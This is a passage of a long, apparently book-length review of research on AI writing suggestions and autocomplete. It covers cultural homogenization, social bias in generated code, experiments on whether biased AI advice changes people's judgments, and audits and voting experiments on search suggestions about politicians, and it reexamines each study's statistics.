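Text length can distort embedding comparisons, however. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and found that, with some embedding programs, longer versions looked much more alike. One of their own earlier findings about political forums was mostly an effect of comment length. The problem was worst in studies that track changes over time or use programs not designed to compare texts. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared groups at a single time with commercial embeddings,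 and Liu and Shu rated no studies of this kind as at risk. The Indian and American groups' essays were also similar in length.

#### What changed in the essays

The clearest examples come from essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and "happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. Essays about biryani, a rice dish, left out details such as regional cooking styles and side dishes when written with suggestions, and included phrases like "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote the essays in each comparison, so some of the differences may come from the writers rather than the suggestions.

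The evidence that suggestions changed people's choices is weak. None of the 24 Indians without suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with three of the 36 with suggestions. The share who chose Christmas barely differed, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. The share who chose an Indian celebrity was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but in groups this small a few people account for the whole difference.

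#### Who saved more time

In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions saved Indians 99 seconds per text (35%) and Americans 71 seconds (30%). The difference between the two savings was not statistically significant. These timings do not support the statement in the paper's summary that suggestions gave Americans greater gains in efficiency.

The claim rests on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Americans did better on that measure, even when the researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions. Indians needed more suggestions to save a similar amount of time, which fits the idea that the suggestions suited them less well. But the measure tends to give a lower score to anyone who accepts many suggestions, whatever their culture. Both groups saved time, and Indians may have saved slightly more.

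### Lost culture or a choice of register

Writing more like an American is not always a loss. People adjust their formality and stock phrases to suit the reader. An Indian employee who accepts "I hope this email finds you well" may want to sound like other people who write work emails in English. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a bias towards conventional wording could help people who are writing in a second language or are new to a type of text.

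Agarwal and colleagues see the convergence as a form of cultural imperialism, in which American companies' products displace other ways of writing. They also worry that future models will learn from this text and become even more uniform. Their argument is stronger for the essays than for the emails, because no convention of English requires a writer to leave the goddess out of a description of Diwali, and readers learn less about the festival without her.

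A newer experiment shows that the pull also occurs when the model's style is not American. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first without AI help. For the other two, they could click a button for a complete draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted expressions such as apologies, polite requests and hedges.

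Without drafts, Japanese participants used more of these expressions than Americans did. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.70 per 100 words, while the apologetic one changed it by only 0.23. For Americans, the apologetic draft raised the count by 4.90, and the direct one lowered it by 0.53. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have the most influence when they clash with the writer's culture.

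Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. On average, at least 87% of the words in each final email came from the draft. Suppose someone normally uses 3 polite expressions per 100 words and keeps 90% of a draft. A draft with 4 such expressions per 100 words will raise their rate by 0.9, and a draft with 10 will raise it by 6.3. The second draft has a larger effect because it is further from the writer's usual rate, even if the writer treats both drafts the same way. The researchers also chose drafts that contrasted as much as possible in style, so everyday drafts would probably shift people less.

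Participants edited the drafts very little. Americans kept 94% of the apologetic draft and 95% of the direct one. Japanese participants kept 90% of the apologetic draft and 87% of the direct one, so they resisted the foreign style only slightly. If accepting a suggestion were mainly a choice of register, people should have rewritten far more of the drafts that did not sound like them. However, these figures cover only participants who asked for both drafts. More than a third of the Americans did not, and some of those who never used a draft said they preferred to write in their own way or did not trust AI with delicate matters.

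Convenience therefore seems to matter more than preference once people have a draft in front of them. A better test of choice would offer suggestions in both styles and make them equally easy to accept. If Indian writers still picked the American style, it would be hard to justify calling the result imperialism. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar approach as a remedy, with a writing tool that asks for samples of the user's own writing and adapts to them. Smart Compose already had a version of this in 2019. Google trained a small extra model on each user's sent emails and combined its predictions with the main model's, which led users to accept about 6% more suggestions. Personal models preserve the habits of people who have already written a lot, but they are less useful to new email users.

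### Social bias in code completions

Coding assistants offer autocomplete to programmers, and can write a whole function, a small reusable piece of a program, from its name or a short description. The code they write can lead to allocation bias, meaning unfairness in who gets an opportunity. Unlike a stereotype in an email, which reaches one reader, a biased function may determine who gets a job interview, and the applicants never see it.

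An invented example shows what such a function might look like. A programmer asks for code that decides whether an applicant is suitable as an engineer, and the assistant writes:

```python
def is_suitable(applicant):
    return (applicant.years_experience >= 3
            and applicant.gender == "male")
```

Only the first condition is relevant to the job. Two applicants with the same experience would get different answers because of their gender. Researchers can detect this by running the function on pairs of people who differ in only one characteristic, much as audits of search suggestions change only the name of the group. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) describes tests of this type in which models write functions to assess candidates for 540 occupations, using details that include gender, race and age. Other tasks concern college admissions and medical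 treatment.

An explicit condition like the one above is easy for a careful programmer to spot. Bias is harder to see in a machine learning pipeline, a program that chooses which columns of a data table to use and then trains a model to make predictions from them, because the column for gender or race may be one name in a long list. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) audited nine language models on writing such pipelines and found that sensitive attributes appeared in 88.3% of cases on average. The rate was highest for CodeGemma 7B, at 98.6%, and lowest for Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in 2025, at 71.2%. Newer coding models may have different rates.

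These rates are high partly because the audit counts any use of a sensitive attribute as bias. This standard, known as "fairness through unawareness", holds that a program should make decisions about people without information on their gender, race or similar characteristics. It has well-known weaknesses. A program that is not given gender may still penalise employment gaps, which are more common among mothers, and developers need gender data to detect this. In medicine, a patient's sex can be relevant. Still, when a coding assistant adds race to a hiring model without comment, the suggestion is not based on any of these considerations, and in many countries the employer could face a discrimination claim.

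Averages over many attributes can also mislead. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, a 2026 benchmark covering seven attributes, the older model Claude 3 Haiku had an overall bias score of 36.33%. Its scores for gender, religion and race were all between 4% and 6%, so most of the total came from age, employment status, marital status and education. Using education to choose between job applicants is often legitimate, and few people would equate it with using race.

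The wording of a request also affects bias in generated code. If a programmer supplies a list of attributes that includes "sex" and asks for a function that uses the list, using sex may be a reasonable reading of the request. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) compared requests like this with ones that let the model select which attributes to use. Bias by sex fell considerably when the model could select, but the functions still showed bias overall. Some of the bias therefore comes from models following the programmer's list too literally, which a programmer can reduce by leaving irrelevant characteristics out of the request.

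## Whether stereotyped suggestions change what people believe about groups

Critics of autocomplete often argue that people who keep seeing a stereotype in suggestions come to believe it, or believe it more firmly. Baker and Potts raised this possibility about search boxes but did not test it on readers. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, extend the worry to writing tools, arguing that if people accept stereotyped suggestions, the finished text may shape the beliefs of both its readers and its writer. Children may be especially easy to influence because they are still forming their views.

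A person may accept a suggestion without agreeing with it, or trust a tool about one case without changing their view of a whole group. A better test of belief would be to ask people about the group after the suggestions have stopped, and compare their answers with those of people who never saw any suggestions. Few experiments do both, and most that come close do not involve autocomplete.

### Choosing traits for strangers with an AI's advice

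In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people judged strangers' characters from photographs, first alone and then with advice from what they thought was an AI. In the first phase, each participant saw 12 men and 12 women and chose from a short list the traits that best fitted each person. All the faces were of young white adults.

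The lists drew on 48 traits that people in earlier research had rated from 1 (strongly associated with the female stereotype) to 5 (strongly associated with the male one). Each list mixed male-linked, female-linked and neutral traits in equal numbers. The researchers then calculated:

stereotyping = average rating of the traits chosen for men − average rating of the traits chosen for women

For example, if the traits someone chose for men averaged 3.2 and those for women averaged 2.9, the score would be 0.3. A score of zero means the person described men and women in equally gendered terms, and a negative score means they reversed the stereotype.

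In the second phase, participants saw 24 new faces, each with a recommendation. Allan and colleagues told them that an AI was helping, but had prepared all the recommendations in advance. Reinforcing advice matched male-linked traits with men's faces and female-linked traits with women's faces, and challenging advice did the opposite. In two of the experiments, the advice was a pair of highlighted traits. In the other two, it was a description of about 30 words that OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 had written around three chosen traits. Some participants in those two experiments got neutral descriptions.

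The last two columns of the table show how much of the recommendations' bias people adopted, calculated by dividing the stereotyping in people's own choices by the stereotyping in the recommendations.

| Experiment | Participants | Form of advice | Adopted from reinforcing advice | Adopted from challenging advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Two highlighted traits | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | 191 | Two highlighted traits | 46% | 29% |
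| 3 | 192 | Description that mostly used the traits word for word | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 196 | Description in GPT-3.5's own words | 51% | 40% |

Every group of participants stereotyped to some extent before getting any advice. Advice that reinforced the stereotypes increased this in all four experiments. Advice that challenged them reversed it, so that people gave men the more feminine traits and women the more masculine ones. Milder advice in Experiment 1, which paired one gendered trait with a neutral one, had similar effects. None of the experiments had a group that did the second phase without advice, but practice or boredom cannot explain why the groups moved in opposite directions.

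Neutral advice had less consistent effects. In experiment 3 it removed the stereotyping entirely, but in experiment 4, where GPT-3.5 could paraphrase the traits, some stereotyping remained. Participants chose the neutral traits less often when the description repeated them less exactly.

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads more easily when it agrees with a stereotype. The percentages in the table exaggerate this difference because they include the stereotyping that participants brought with them. Suppose the recommended traits for men and women differ by 2 points, and a participant's own choices normally differ by 0.2. The participant takes the advice 40% of the time and otherwise chooses as before. With reinforcing advice, the score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92, or 46% of the bias in the advice. With challenging advice, it is −0.8 + 0.12 = −0.68, or 34%, even though the participant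 was equally willing to follow both. In experiments 3 and 4, the gap between the two kinds of advice was not statistically significant.

When people saw women's faces, they picked the recommended traits about equally often whether the advice reinforced or challenged stereotypes. When they saw men's faces, they followed advice that challenged stereotypes less often than advice that reinforced them. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have weakened stereotypes about women but left those about men mostly unchanged, though they did not test this explanation.

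These results are strong evidence that a biased assistant changes people's choices while they are using it, but much weaker evidence that it changes their beliefs about groups. Participants thought that the AI had analysed each photograph, so someone who gave a man a feminine trait may have trusted the AI about that man without changing their view of men in general. The advice also stayed on the screen while they chose. After the last face, Allan and colleagues asked participants about the AI but did not have them judge more faces without its advice, so the experiments cannot show whether the change outlasted the advice.

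### Repeating an AI's mistakes after it has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, included a phase after the AI advice stopped, though their task did not involve social groups. Participants looked at simulated tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and diagnosed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and for the rest the rule was reversed. The supposed AI labelled most samples correctly but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

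In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples with or without the AI. Those with it misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten problem samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without the AI. People who had used the AI got 35% of the problem samples wrong while they had it and 18% afterwards. The group that never had it got 6% and 5% wrong, so a little under half of the AI's effect remained after it was removed.

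People also showed the bias on samples the AI had never labelled. Vicente and Matute included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for people who had not.

In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in one order or the other. Those who started with it got 37% of the problem samples wrong, and still got 33% wrong without it. Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes, although Vicente and Matute had hoped it would. The error rate in that group rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI. Most participants (80.7%) said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that a system is unreliable does not necessarily stop people from copying it.

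Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour in the long term, but the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so it did not test long-term effects. They suggest that people kept making errors because they may have learned a new rule from the AI, or because they may have needed time to start paying attention again after relying on it. Only learning a new rule would resemble a change of belief. The results for the evenly split samples fit that explanation better, since inattention alone would not push ambiguous answers in a particular direction.

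### Small biases that grow between people and machines

An AI can also exaggerate a bias that it learned from people and then pass it back to them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and favouring the more common answer was an easy way to predict them.

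Another 50 people then did the task with this network. They judged each group of faces before seeing the network's answer, so they could not copy it. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. That share rose gradually as they worked with it, to 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change.

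By swapping the labels, the researchers found that the network's influence came partly from its answers and partly from being labelled an AI. When they presented the network as another person, the share of "more sad" answers rose to only 55.3%. When they presented human answers as an AI's, it rose to 54.6%, although human answers labelled as human had no lasting influence.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with pictures of financial managers comes closer to testing beliefs about social groups. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. The 100 participants in the experiment repeatedly looked at six faces (one white, one Asian and one black person of each sex) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group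 saw abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

After seeing the generated images, participants chose the white man 38.20% of the time, up from 32.36%. In the control group, his share fell slightly, from 28.42% to 27.28%. This experiment has much of what a test of belief needs, since it measured choices before and after, included a control group and showed no AI images during the final questions. The pictures influenced participants even though they knew an AI had made them.

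However, participants began the final task soon after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish whether the bias lasts. Participants also judged who was likely to have a particular job, and people can revise that estimate without deciding that white men are better with money. Similarly, someone who sees many female nurses can expect the next nurse to be a woman without thinking that men make bad nurses.

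### When the bias disappeared with the AI

In one experiment about race, people stopped following a biased AI once they no longer had its help. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin asked participants to act as travel agents bidding for rooms in New York. Lower bids earned participants more, but bids below what the host would accept earned nothing. For the first ten listings, most participants saw an AI's prediction of the host's price. One version of the AI was trained to be nearly neutral between black and white hosts, while another had almost no such constraint. Participants then bid on ten more listings without the AI.

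While people were using the more biased version of the AI, it made their bids less fair to black hosts. Colour-coded explanations of the AI's predictions also made the bids less fair, even though the explanations showed that the host's race had lowered the price. Once people no longer had the AI, their bids did not differ significantly by the host's race, whichever version they had used.

This does not prove that the influence disappeared, since an experiment can miss a small effect. But it gives reason not to assume that people will keep a racial bias just because they keep an error about coloured cells. Wang and colleagues' participants had less opportunity to learn from the AI, with ten tasks compared with 40 or 60 in the tissue experiments. They may also have recognised the racial bias as unfair and avoided it when deciding alone. Neither explanation has much to do with whether their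 views of black hosts changed, because a bid measures what people do with someone else's money.

### From cells and faces to beliefs about groups

The persistence experiments with cells and emotional faces show that people can learn a bias from a machine within an hour, but not how easily the same process would change beliefs about women or Muslims. Participants have no prior opinion about an invented disease, whereas most adults have heard common stereotypes for decades. A suggestion that repeats a familiar stereotype gives them little new information, and they weigh one that contradicts it against everything else they have heard.

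The AI in these experiments also answered the question that participants were trying to answer, and repeated its bias dozens or hundreds of times. A search suggestion such as "why are women so controlling" instead appears while the user is typing something else, contains a claim inside a question, and seems to come from other people's searches. Users might ignore it for those reasons, or they might take it as a sign that many people agree. An experiment with supposedly expert advice cannot show which reaction is more common.

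Baumler and Daumé's experiment was closer to everyday autocomplete. In it, 414 people each wrote seven short stories on a smartphone, 340 of them with a keyboard that suggested up to three next words and 74 without suggestions. For each story, the researchers set the model either to follow gender stereotypes or to contradict them. The table shows the number of male characters per female character in three of the stories where the writer decided the character's gender.

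| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Challenging suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

The stereotyped suggestions seem to have a large effect, but none of the differences from unaided writing was statistically significant. For presidents, the ratios correspond to 44 men and 3 women in 74 unaided stories, and 103 men and 3 women in 176 stories with stereotyped suggestions. The president was a man in about 59% of stories in both groups, and many of the other stories didn't specify the president's gender.

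Suggestions that challenged stereotypes affected the stories, though male characters still outnumbered female ones. Writers rejected suggestions of a female detective or president more often than suggestions of a male one. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard would have to suggest female detectives 52.2% of the time for women to make up 26.3% of the detectives in the stories, their actual share in the United States.

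In the trait experiments, by contrast, reinforcing advice clearly increased stereotyping. The results probably differ because people writing the stories already made nearly every president a man, which left less room for an increase than when people chose from a balanced list of traits. Single words suggested by a keyboard may also influence people less than an AI's supposed analysis of a photograph.

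Baumler and Daumé examined what participants wrote in their stories but did not test whether the suggestions changed participants' beliefs. They asked participants how warm, competent and conservative their ten closest friends considered different groups, but first showed them a one-minute video of kittens to reduce the suggestions' effect on the answers. The answers would also be hard to use as a test of influence because the same person could get stereotyped suggestions for one story and ones that challenged stereotypes for the next.

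The survey did show that beliefs can affect which suggestions people accept. Participants who rated women as more competent than men wrote more female detectives when the keyboard suggested them. So outside an experiment, a link between stereotyped beliefs and stereotyped writing would not show which caused the other. Researchers have found changes in attitudes on public issues after people write with one-sided assistants, but Baumler and Daumé suspect that stereotypes are harder to shift than such opinions.

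### Telling people that statements came from an AI

In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), 122 native Spanish speakers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the questionnaires contained 40 statements each. Half of these statements came from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The researchers wrote the other half to describe established facts about gender, such as "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power".

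One questionnaire did not give the source of the statements. With the other, participants learned that an AI had generated some of them, but not which ones. A third questionnaire, used as a control, contained 40 outdated beliefs, such as the idea that cold weather is the main cause of colds. Each of four groups completed two questionnaires, five days apart.

| Group | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire |
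|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | AI label |
| 2 | AI label | No information |
| 3 | No information | Outdated beliefs |
| 4 | Outdated beliefs | AI label |

The label did not change overall agreement, which had a median of 4 and a mean of 3.6 with or without it. The median for the statements from Google was 3, the neutral point of the scale, both with and without the label. The factual statements had a median of 4 without the label. The label slowed people's responses to the factual statements by about a third of a second, but this was statistically significant only for those who saw the label in the second round.

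Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less carefully than human writing, but people could also have given equal ratings because they examined both equally carefully. The label was also vague, and the two questionnaires contained different statements, so a difference in wording could have hidden a small effect of the label. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, telling participants that answers came from an AI made the answers more influential, but those participants were judging faces they had seen for half a second. People asked whether men suppress their feelings can draw on years of experience, so they have less reason to care who wrote the sentence.

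None of this tests whether exposure to suggestions changes beliefs. Everyone who rated the Google statements read them, so comparing ratings with and without the label shows only whether information about the source affected the ratings. If reading the statements had strengthened everyone's stereotypes by the same amount, the two sets of ratings would still have matched. The neutral median does not show that participants resisted the stereotypes either, because nobody measured their beliefs beforehand.

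The design does allow a rough test of the effect of exposure. By the second round, group 1 had read 20 of Google's statements five days earlier, while group 4 had read outdated beliefs instead. Both groups then rated the same questionnaire with the same label. Higher agreement in group 1 might have suggested a lasting effect, but Serrano and colleagues do not report this comparison. With about 30 people in each group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

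### The missing field experiment

No one has yet followed people for months while they use real autocomplete. Such an experiment would randomly assign volunteers to see either the ordinary suggestions about social groups or none, and perhaps assign others to see suggestions that challenge stereotypes. Researchers would measure beliefs before the experiment, at the end, and again several weeks after turning off these suggestions for everyone. They would have to ask the questions in a separate survey so that participants did not connect them with their search box or keyboard.

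Allan and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically deploy biased systems where decisions have consequences. Turning off suggestions for some users would avoid most of this problem, because the others would see only what they would have seen anyway. Researchers would also have to record which suggestions appeared, since many people may never type an opening that brings up a stereotype.

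Because people rarely see stereotyped suggestions, an experiment on their effects needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of effect size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ *d*² people in each. If stereotyped suggestions shifted everyone's beliefs by 0.1 standard deviations, 1,600 people per group would be enough. If only one participant in ten saw such a suggestion, the average shift would be 0.01 standard deviations and each group would need 160,000 people. Researchers could reduce that number by recruiting people who often search for information about the stereotyped groups, but a representative experiment would probably need the cooperation of a company such as Google.

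## Search suggestions about politicians

Many people look up candidates before they vote. If a search engine suggested "scandal" after one candidate's name and "biography" after another's, it could send voters to different pages. This could affect elections if suggestions favour some politicians over others and the difference is enough to change votes. The most systematic audits of suggestions come from Germany, and the best-known experiments on whether they change votes come from the United States.

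### Gender, age and party in German suggestions

For *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions*, Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues collected suggestions for 629 members of the German parliament from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Their program requested suggestions twice a day from February to June 2017, ahead of that year's federal election. Only 85 of more than 10,000 different suggestions appeared on all three engines, partly because the researchers used German settings for Google and Bing but English ones for DuckDuckGo.

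The researchers kept the single-word suggestions and used a program to sort them by meaning into three groups: politics and economics ("treasurer"), personal matters ("wife", "pregnant") and places. They then calculated what share of each politician's suggestions fell into the first two groups.

The share of personal suggestions was 2.4 percentage points lower for men than for women of the same age, party and home state. It would be about 27% for a typical 40-year-old woman from the centre-right CDU and about 25% for a comparable man. In a list of ten, the difference is about a quarter of one suggestion. The share was also lower for older politicians, and about 4 points higher for Green politicians than for those from the CDU. Gender, age, party and home state together explained only about 6% of the variation between politicians. Bonart and colleagues found no significant pattern in political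 suggestions.

Their method counted each distinct suggestion once, so one that appeared on a single day had the same weight as one that appeared for four months. Schaer, who worked on that study, and his colleague Haak tried to correct this in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, which dates from 2021 but went online in January 2026. The paper uses an extended version of the same collection, covering 34 months and about 1,200 politicians whose gender, age, party and home state were known.

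### Giving more weight to the top of the list

Haak and Schaer scored how prominent a topic was in each politician's suggestions:

score = sum over ranks *i* from 1 to 10 of (2^*p* − 1) ÷ log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *p* is the share of the suggestions at rank *i* that concern the topic. If a personal suggestion always comes first, *p* is 1 at that rank and the suggestion adds 1 ÷ log₂(2) = 1 to the score. If it always comes eighth, it adds 1 ÷ log₂(9), or about 0.32. Personal suggestions at ranks 8, 9 and 10 together add about 0.91, which is less than a single one at the top, although a plain count would give them three times as much weight. A personal suggestion that comes first only half the time adds about 0.41.

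For political topics, the average score was 0.70 for men and 0.49 for women. Both scores are low, since a list of only political suggestions would score about 4.5. Political suggestions also appeared about one rank lower for women. For personal topics, there was no significant difference between women and men. In both studies, then, suggestions about women were less focused on their work, but the gap appeared in different topics.

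Older politicians had more political suggestions and fewer personal ones. Haak and Schaer's comparison of people under and over 40 looks unreliable because the two groups add up to all 2,510 names in the analysis, even though only 1,253 had a recorded age. But a separate analysis by decade of age supports the same conclusion about older politicians.

Politicians from the Greens and the far-right AfD had more personal and fewer political suggestions than those from the CDU. Since the Greens and the AfD are at opposite ends of German politics, the pattern does not look like a slant to the left or right. As in the earlier study, the politicians' characteristics explained little of the variation, at most 7% for any topic.

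### Feeding the suggestions back in

Someone who picks a suggestion and then refines the search will see many more suggestions than the first ten. Recursive querying imitates this by entering each suggestion as a new query, collecting the suggestions that appear, and repeating the process. This produces a tree of suggestions with the politician's name at its root. For example, Google's suggestions for Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, led from "address" to "address private" and then to "address private potsdam".

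Haak and Schaer used this method in a paper they presented in 2022, although it too went online in January 2026. Over two days in February 2022, they followed Google's suggestions for 55 leading politicians through eight levels and collected 21,407 suggestions. They removed branches that were no longer about the politician. The name of the minister Volker Wissing, for instance, led to "wissing", which is also a place. They dropped the former minister Gerd Müller altogether because most of the suggestions were about a footballer with the same name.

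This time women had more political suggestions than men, the opposite of what Haak and Schaer had found before.

| Study | Data | Political suggestions | Personal suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonart and colleagues | Top suggestions, 4 months of 2017 | No significant difference | Slightly more for women |
| Haak and Schaer, 2021 | Top suggestions, 34 months | Fewer and lower-ranked for women | No significant difference |
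| Haak and Schaer, 2022 | Recursive querying, 2 days of 2022 | More for women | No significant difference |

Haak and Schaer suspect that suggestions deeper in the tree differ from those at the top. The recursive study also included multi-word suggestions, which the earlier studies had mostly left out, and it did not weight suggestions by rank. The researchers had no evidence on how much attention people pay to a suggestion several steps down.

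The reversal could also be due to chance or to which politicians held office. The *p*-value for the gender difference was 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers had tested several characteristics against several topics. Google also gave serving ministers more political suggestions than it gave other politicians, and the analysis of gender did not adjust for this. If a larger share of the women than of the men were ministers, that alone could produce the result. With only 54 politicians left in the sample, the recursive study neither confirms nor refutes the earlier findings.

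All three studies measured the topics of suggestions, and a topic is a poor guide to whether a suggestion helps or harms a politician. In the 2017 data, "prosecutor" and "treasurer" are both in the group of political terms, so two rivals could have equal shares of political suggestions even if "prosecutor" was suggested for only one of them.

### The pull of a negative suggestion

Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, has studied negative suggestions and argues that a search company could help a candidate by hiding negative suggestions about that person while leaving those about the rival. He calls the influence of suggestions on opinions the search suggestion effect. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) first described an experiment testing this effect on votes. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein,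 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, included a draft of a journal article that was published in 2024.

The article begins with four experiments on what people click. In the first, 609 Americans saw lists of search suggestions for the 2016 vice-presidential candidates, Democrat Tim Kaine and Republican Mike Pence. They had to choose one suggestion from each list or type their own. Each candidate had two lists, one with "scandal" and the other with "office" in the same position. "Scandal" drew 41.6% of the clicks in the lists where it appeared, 5.8 times as many as "office". Among undecided voters, it drew 14.8 times as many.

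People chose negative suggestions more often for the opposing party's candidate. Liberals chose "Pence scandal" 53.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 22.4%. Conservatives chose "Kaine scandal" more often than "Pence scandal", though the difference was not statistically significant in this first experiment. In a second experiment, with 1,126 people, Epstein and his co-authors varied the position of "scandal" in the list, and it got more clicks the higher it appeared. It still drew 45% of clicks overall, but the ratio of its clicks to those for "office" fell to 2.6.

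"Scandal" may attract clicks because it is more intriguing than "office", not because it is negative. The third experiment partly controlled for this by using words that were about equally common and equally exciting. The single negative word, "suicide", had a 45% chance of being clicked, compared with 10% for a neutral or positive word. Negative words therefore do seem to attract more clicks, at least from people with nothing particular to look up. Someone looking for a candidate's position on taxes has less reason to click on "scandal".

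A fourth experiment, with 302 people, compared lists of two, four and eight suggestions. The chance that people clicked the negative suggestion was 51% with two suggestions, 39% with four and 23% with eight. Epstein nevertheless concludes that four is the best number for manipulating searches, and notes that Google showed four on computers from 2010 until October 2017. He reasons that short lists lead more people to type their own query. That is true, but even after adjusting for it, two suggestions would have drawn more negative clicks than four.

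### Where the 90/10 split comes from

In the 2018 paper's experiment on votes, 661 Americans read basic information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Epstein chose a foreign election so that participants would be undecided. Participants said whom they would vote for, then used an imitation of Google with one candidate's name already in the search box and, for most participants, four suggestions underneath. Clicking a positive suggestion led to search results that favoured that candidate, and clicking a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. After up to 15 minutes of reading, participants said again how they would vote.

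| Suggestions about the candidate | Change in support for the candidate |
|---|---|
| None (straight to favourable results) | +37.1% |
| Four positive | +35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | +1.8% |
| Four negative | −43.4% |

Epstein and colleagues add 35.6 to 43.4, call the total of 79 a winning margin of nearly 80%, and conclude that suggestions can turn a 50/50 split among undecided people into 90/10. Adding the figures is valid if they are changes in percentage points, undecided voters start evenly divided between candidates A and B, half of them look up A and see only positive suggestions, and the other half look up B and see only negative ones. A then gets 85.6% of the votes in the first group and 93.4% in the second, or 89.5% overall.

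But the changes may be relative. Support that starts at 50% and grows by 35.6% of that reaches only 67.8%, and on this reading A would end up with about 70% of the undecided vote. The paper describes its measure as "the increase in the proportion of people" likely to vote for the favoured candidate, which could mean a relative or an absolute increase, and it gives no vote counts that would show which is meant.

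The 90/10 figure also requires every suggestion about B to be negative. A less conspicuous manipulation would hide all negative suggestions about A and show one about B. Based on the result for three positive suggestions and one negative, A would then get about 67% of undecided voters if the changes are in percentage points, and about 58% if they are relative. Either would be a large effect, but much smaller than 90/10.

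The suggestions seem to have persuaded people only by determining which pages they read. People who saw no suggestions and went straight to favourable results moved as far as those who saw four positive suggestions. In the mixed group, the negative suggestion received more than 40% of the clicks. If the exact share was 43%, and people moved as far as those in the corresponding all-positive or all-negative group, the expected change would be 0.57 × 35.6 − 0.43 × 43.4, or about 1.6, which is close to the actual change of 1.8.

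The journal article describes a similar experiment with 340 people. Data collection began on 19 September 2017, the day Epstein submitted his summary of the earlier results, so the participants must be different. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the published article puts the possible change at "more than a 90/10 split". A second sample makes a chance result less likely, but both experiments came from the same laboratory and used much the same design.

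### From the laboratory to an election

The results pages in these experiments were far more one-sided than ordinary search results. Epstein and his co-authors took 30 real web pages about the Australian politicians Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, had five people rate which candidate each page favoured, and ordered the pages from those most favourable to one candidate to those most favourable to the other. On a real search engine, a hostile suggestion can lead to mixed results, as the linguist Nic Subtirelu found when he followed one about black people. Epstein did not test negative suggestions that led to balanced results, which would have shown the suggestions' effect without the slanted pages.

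Participants also had almost no other information about the candidates. The researchers excluded anyone who knew much about Australian politics or either candidate, and gave the rest about 140 words on each. An American voter usually knows which party a candidate belongs to, and hears from both campaigns, the news and other people for months. The first experiment suggests that party loyalty matters, since liberals mostly avoided the scandal about their own side's candidate.

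The experiments measured opinions immediately after a single session, so the effect could have faded by the next day. Epstein told the Daily Caller News Foundation that his result was "likely the upper limit" for the real world. But he also argued that voters see manipulated suggestions dozens or hundreds of times, and that his research on repeated exposure shows the effects add up. Repetition could well strengthen the influence, but rival messages are also repeated during a campaign, and a voter who has already read about a scandal may not click on it again.

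Even a large effect on undecided voters has a much smaller effect on the total vote. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided and half of them see the suggestions. If the manipulation raises the favoured candidate's support in this group from 50% to 90%, the candidate gains 2 percentage points of the total vote. If a tenth of the effect lasts until election day, the gain is 0.2 points. That could still decide a very close election, but nobody has measured how much of the effect lasts.

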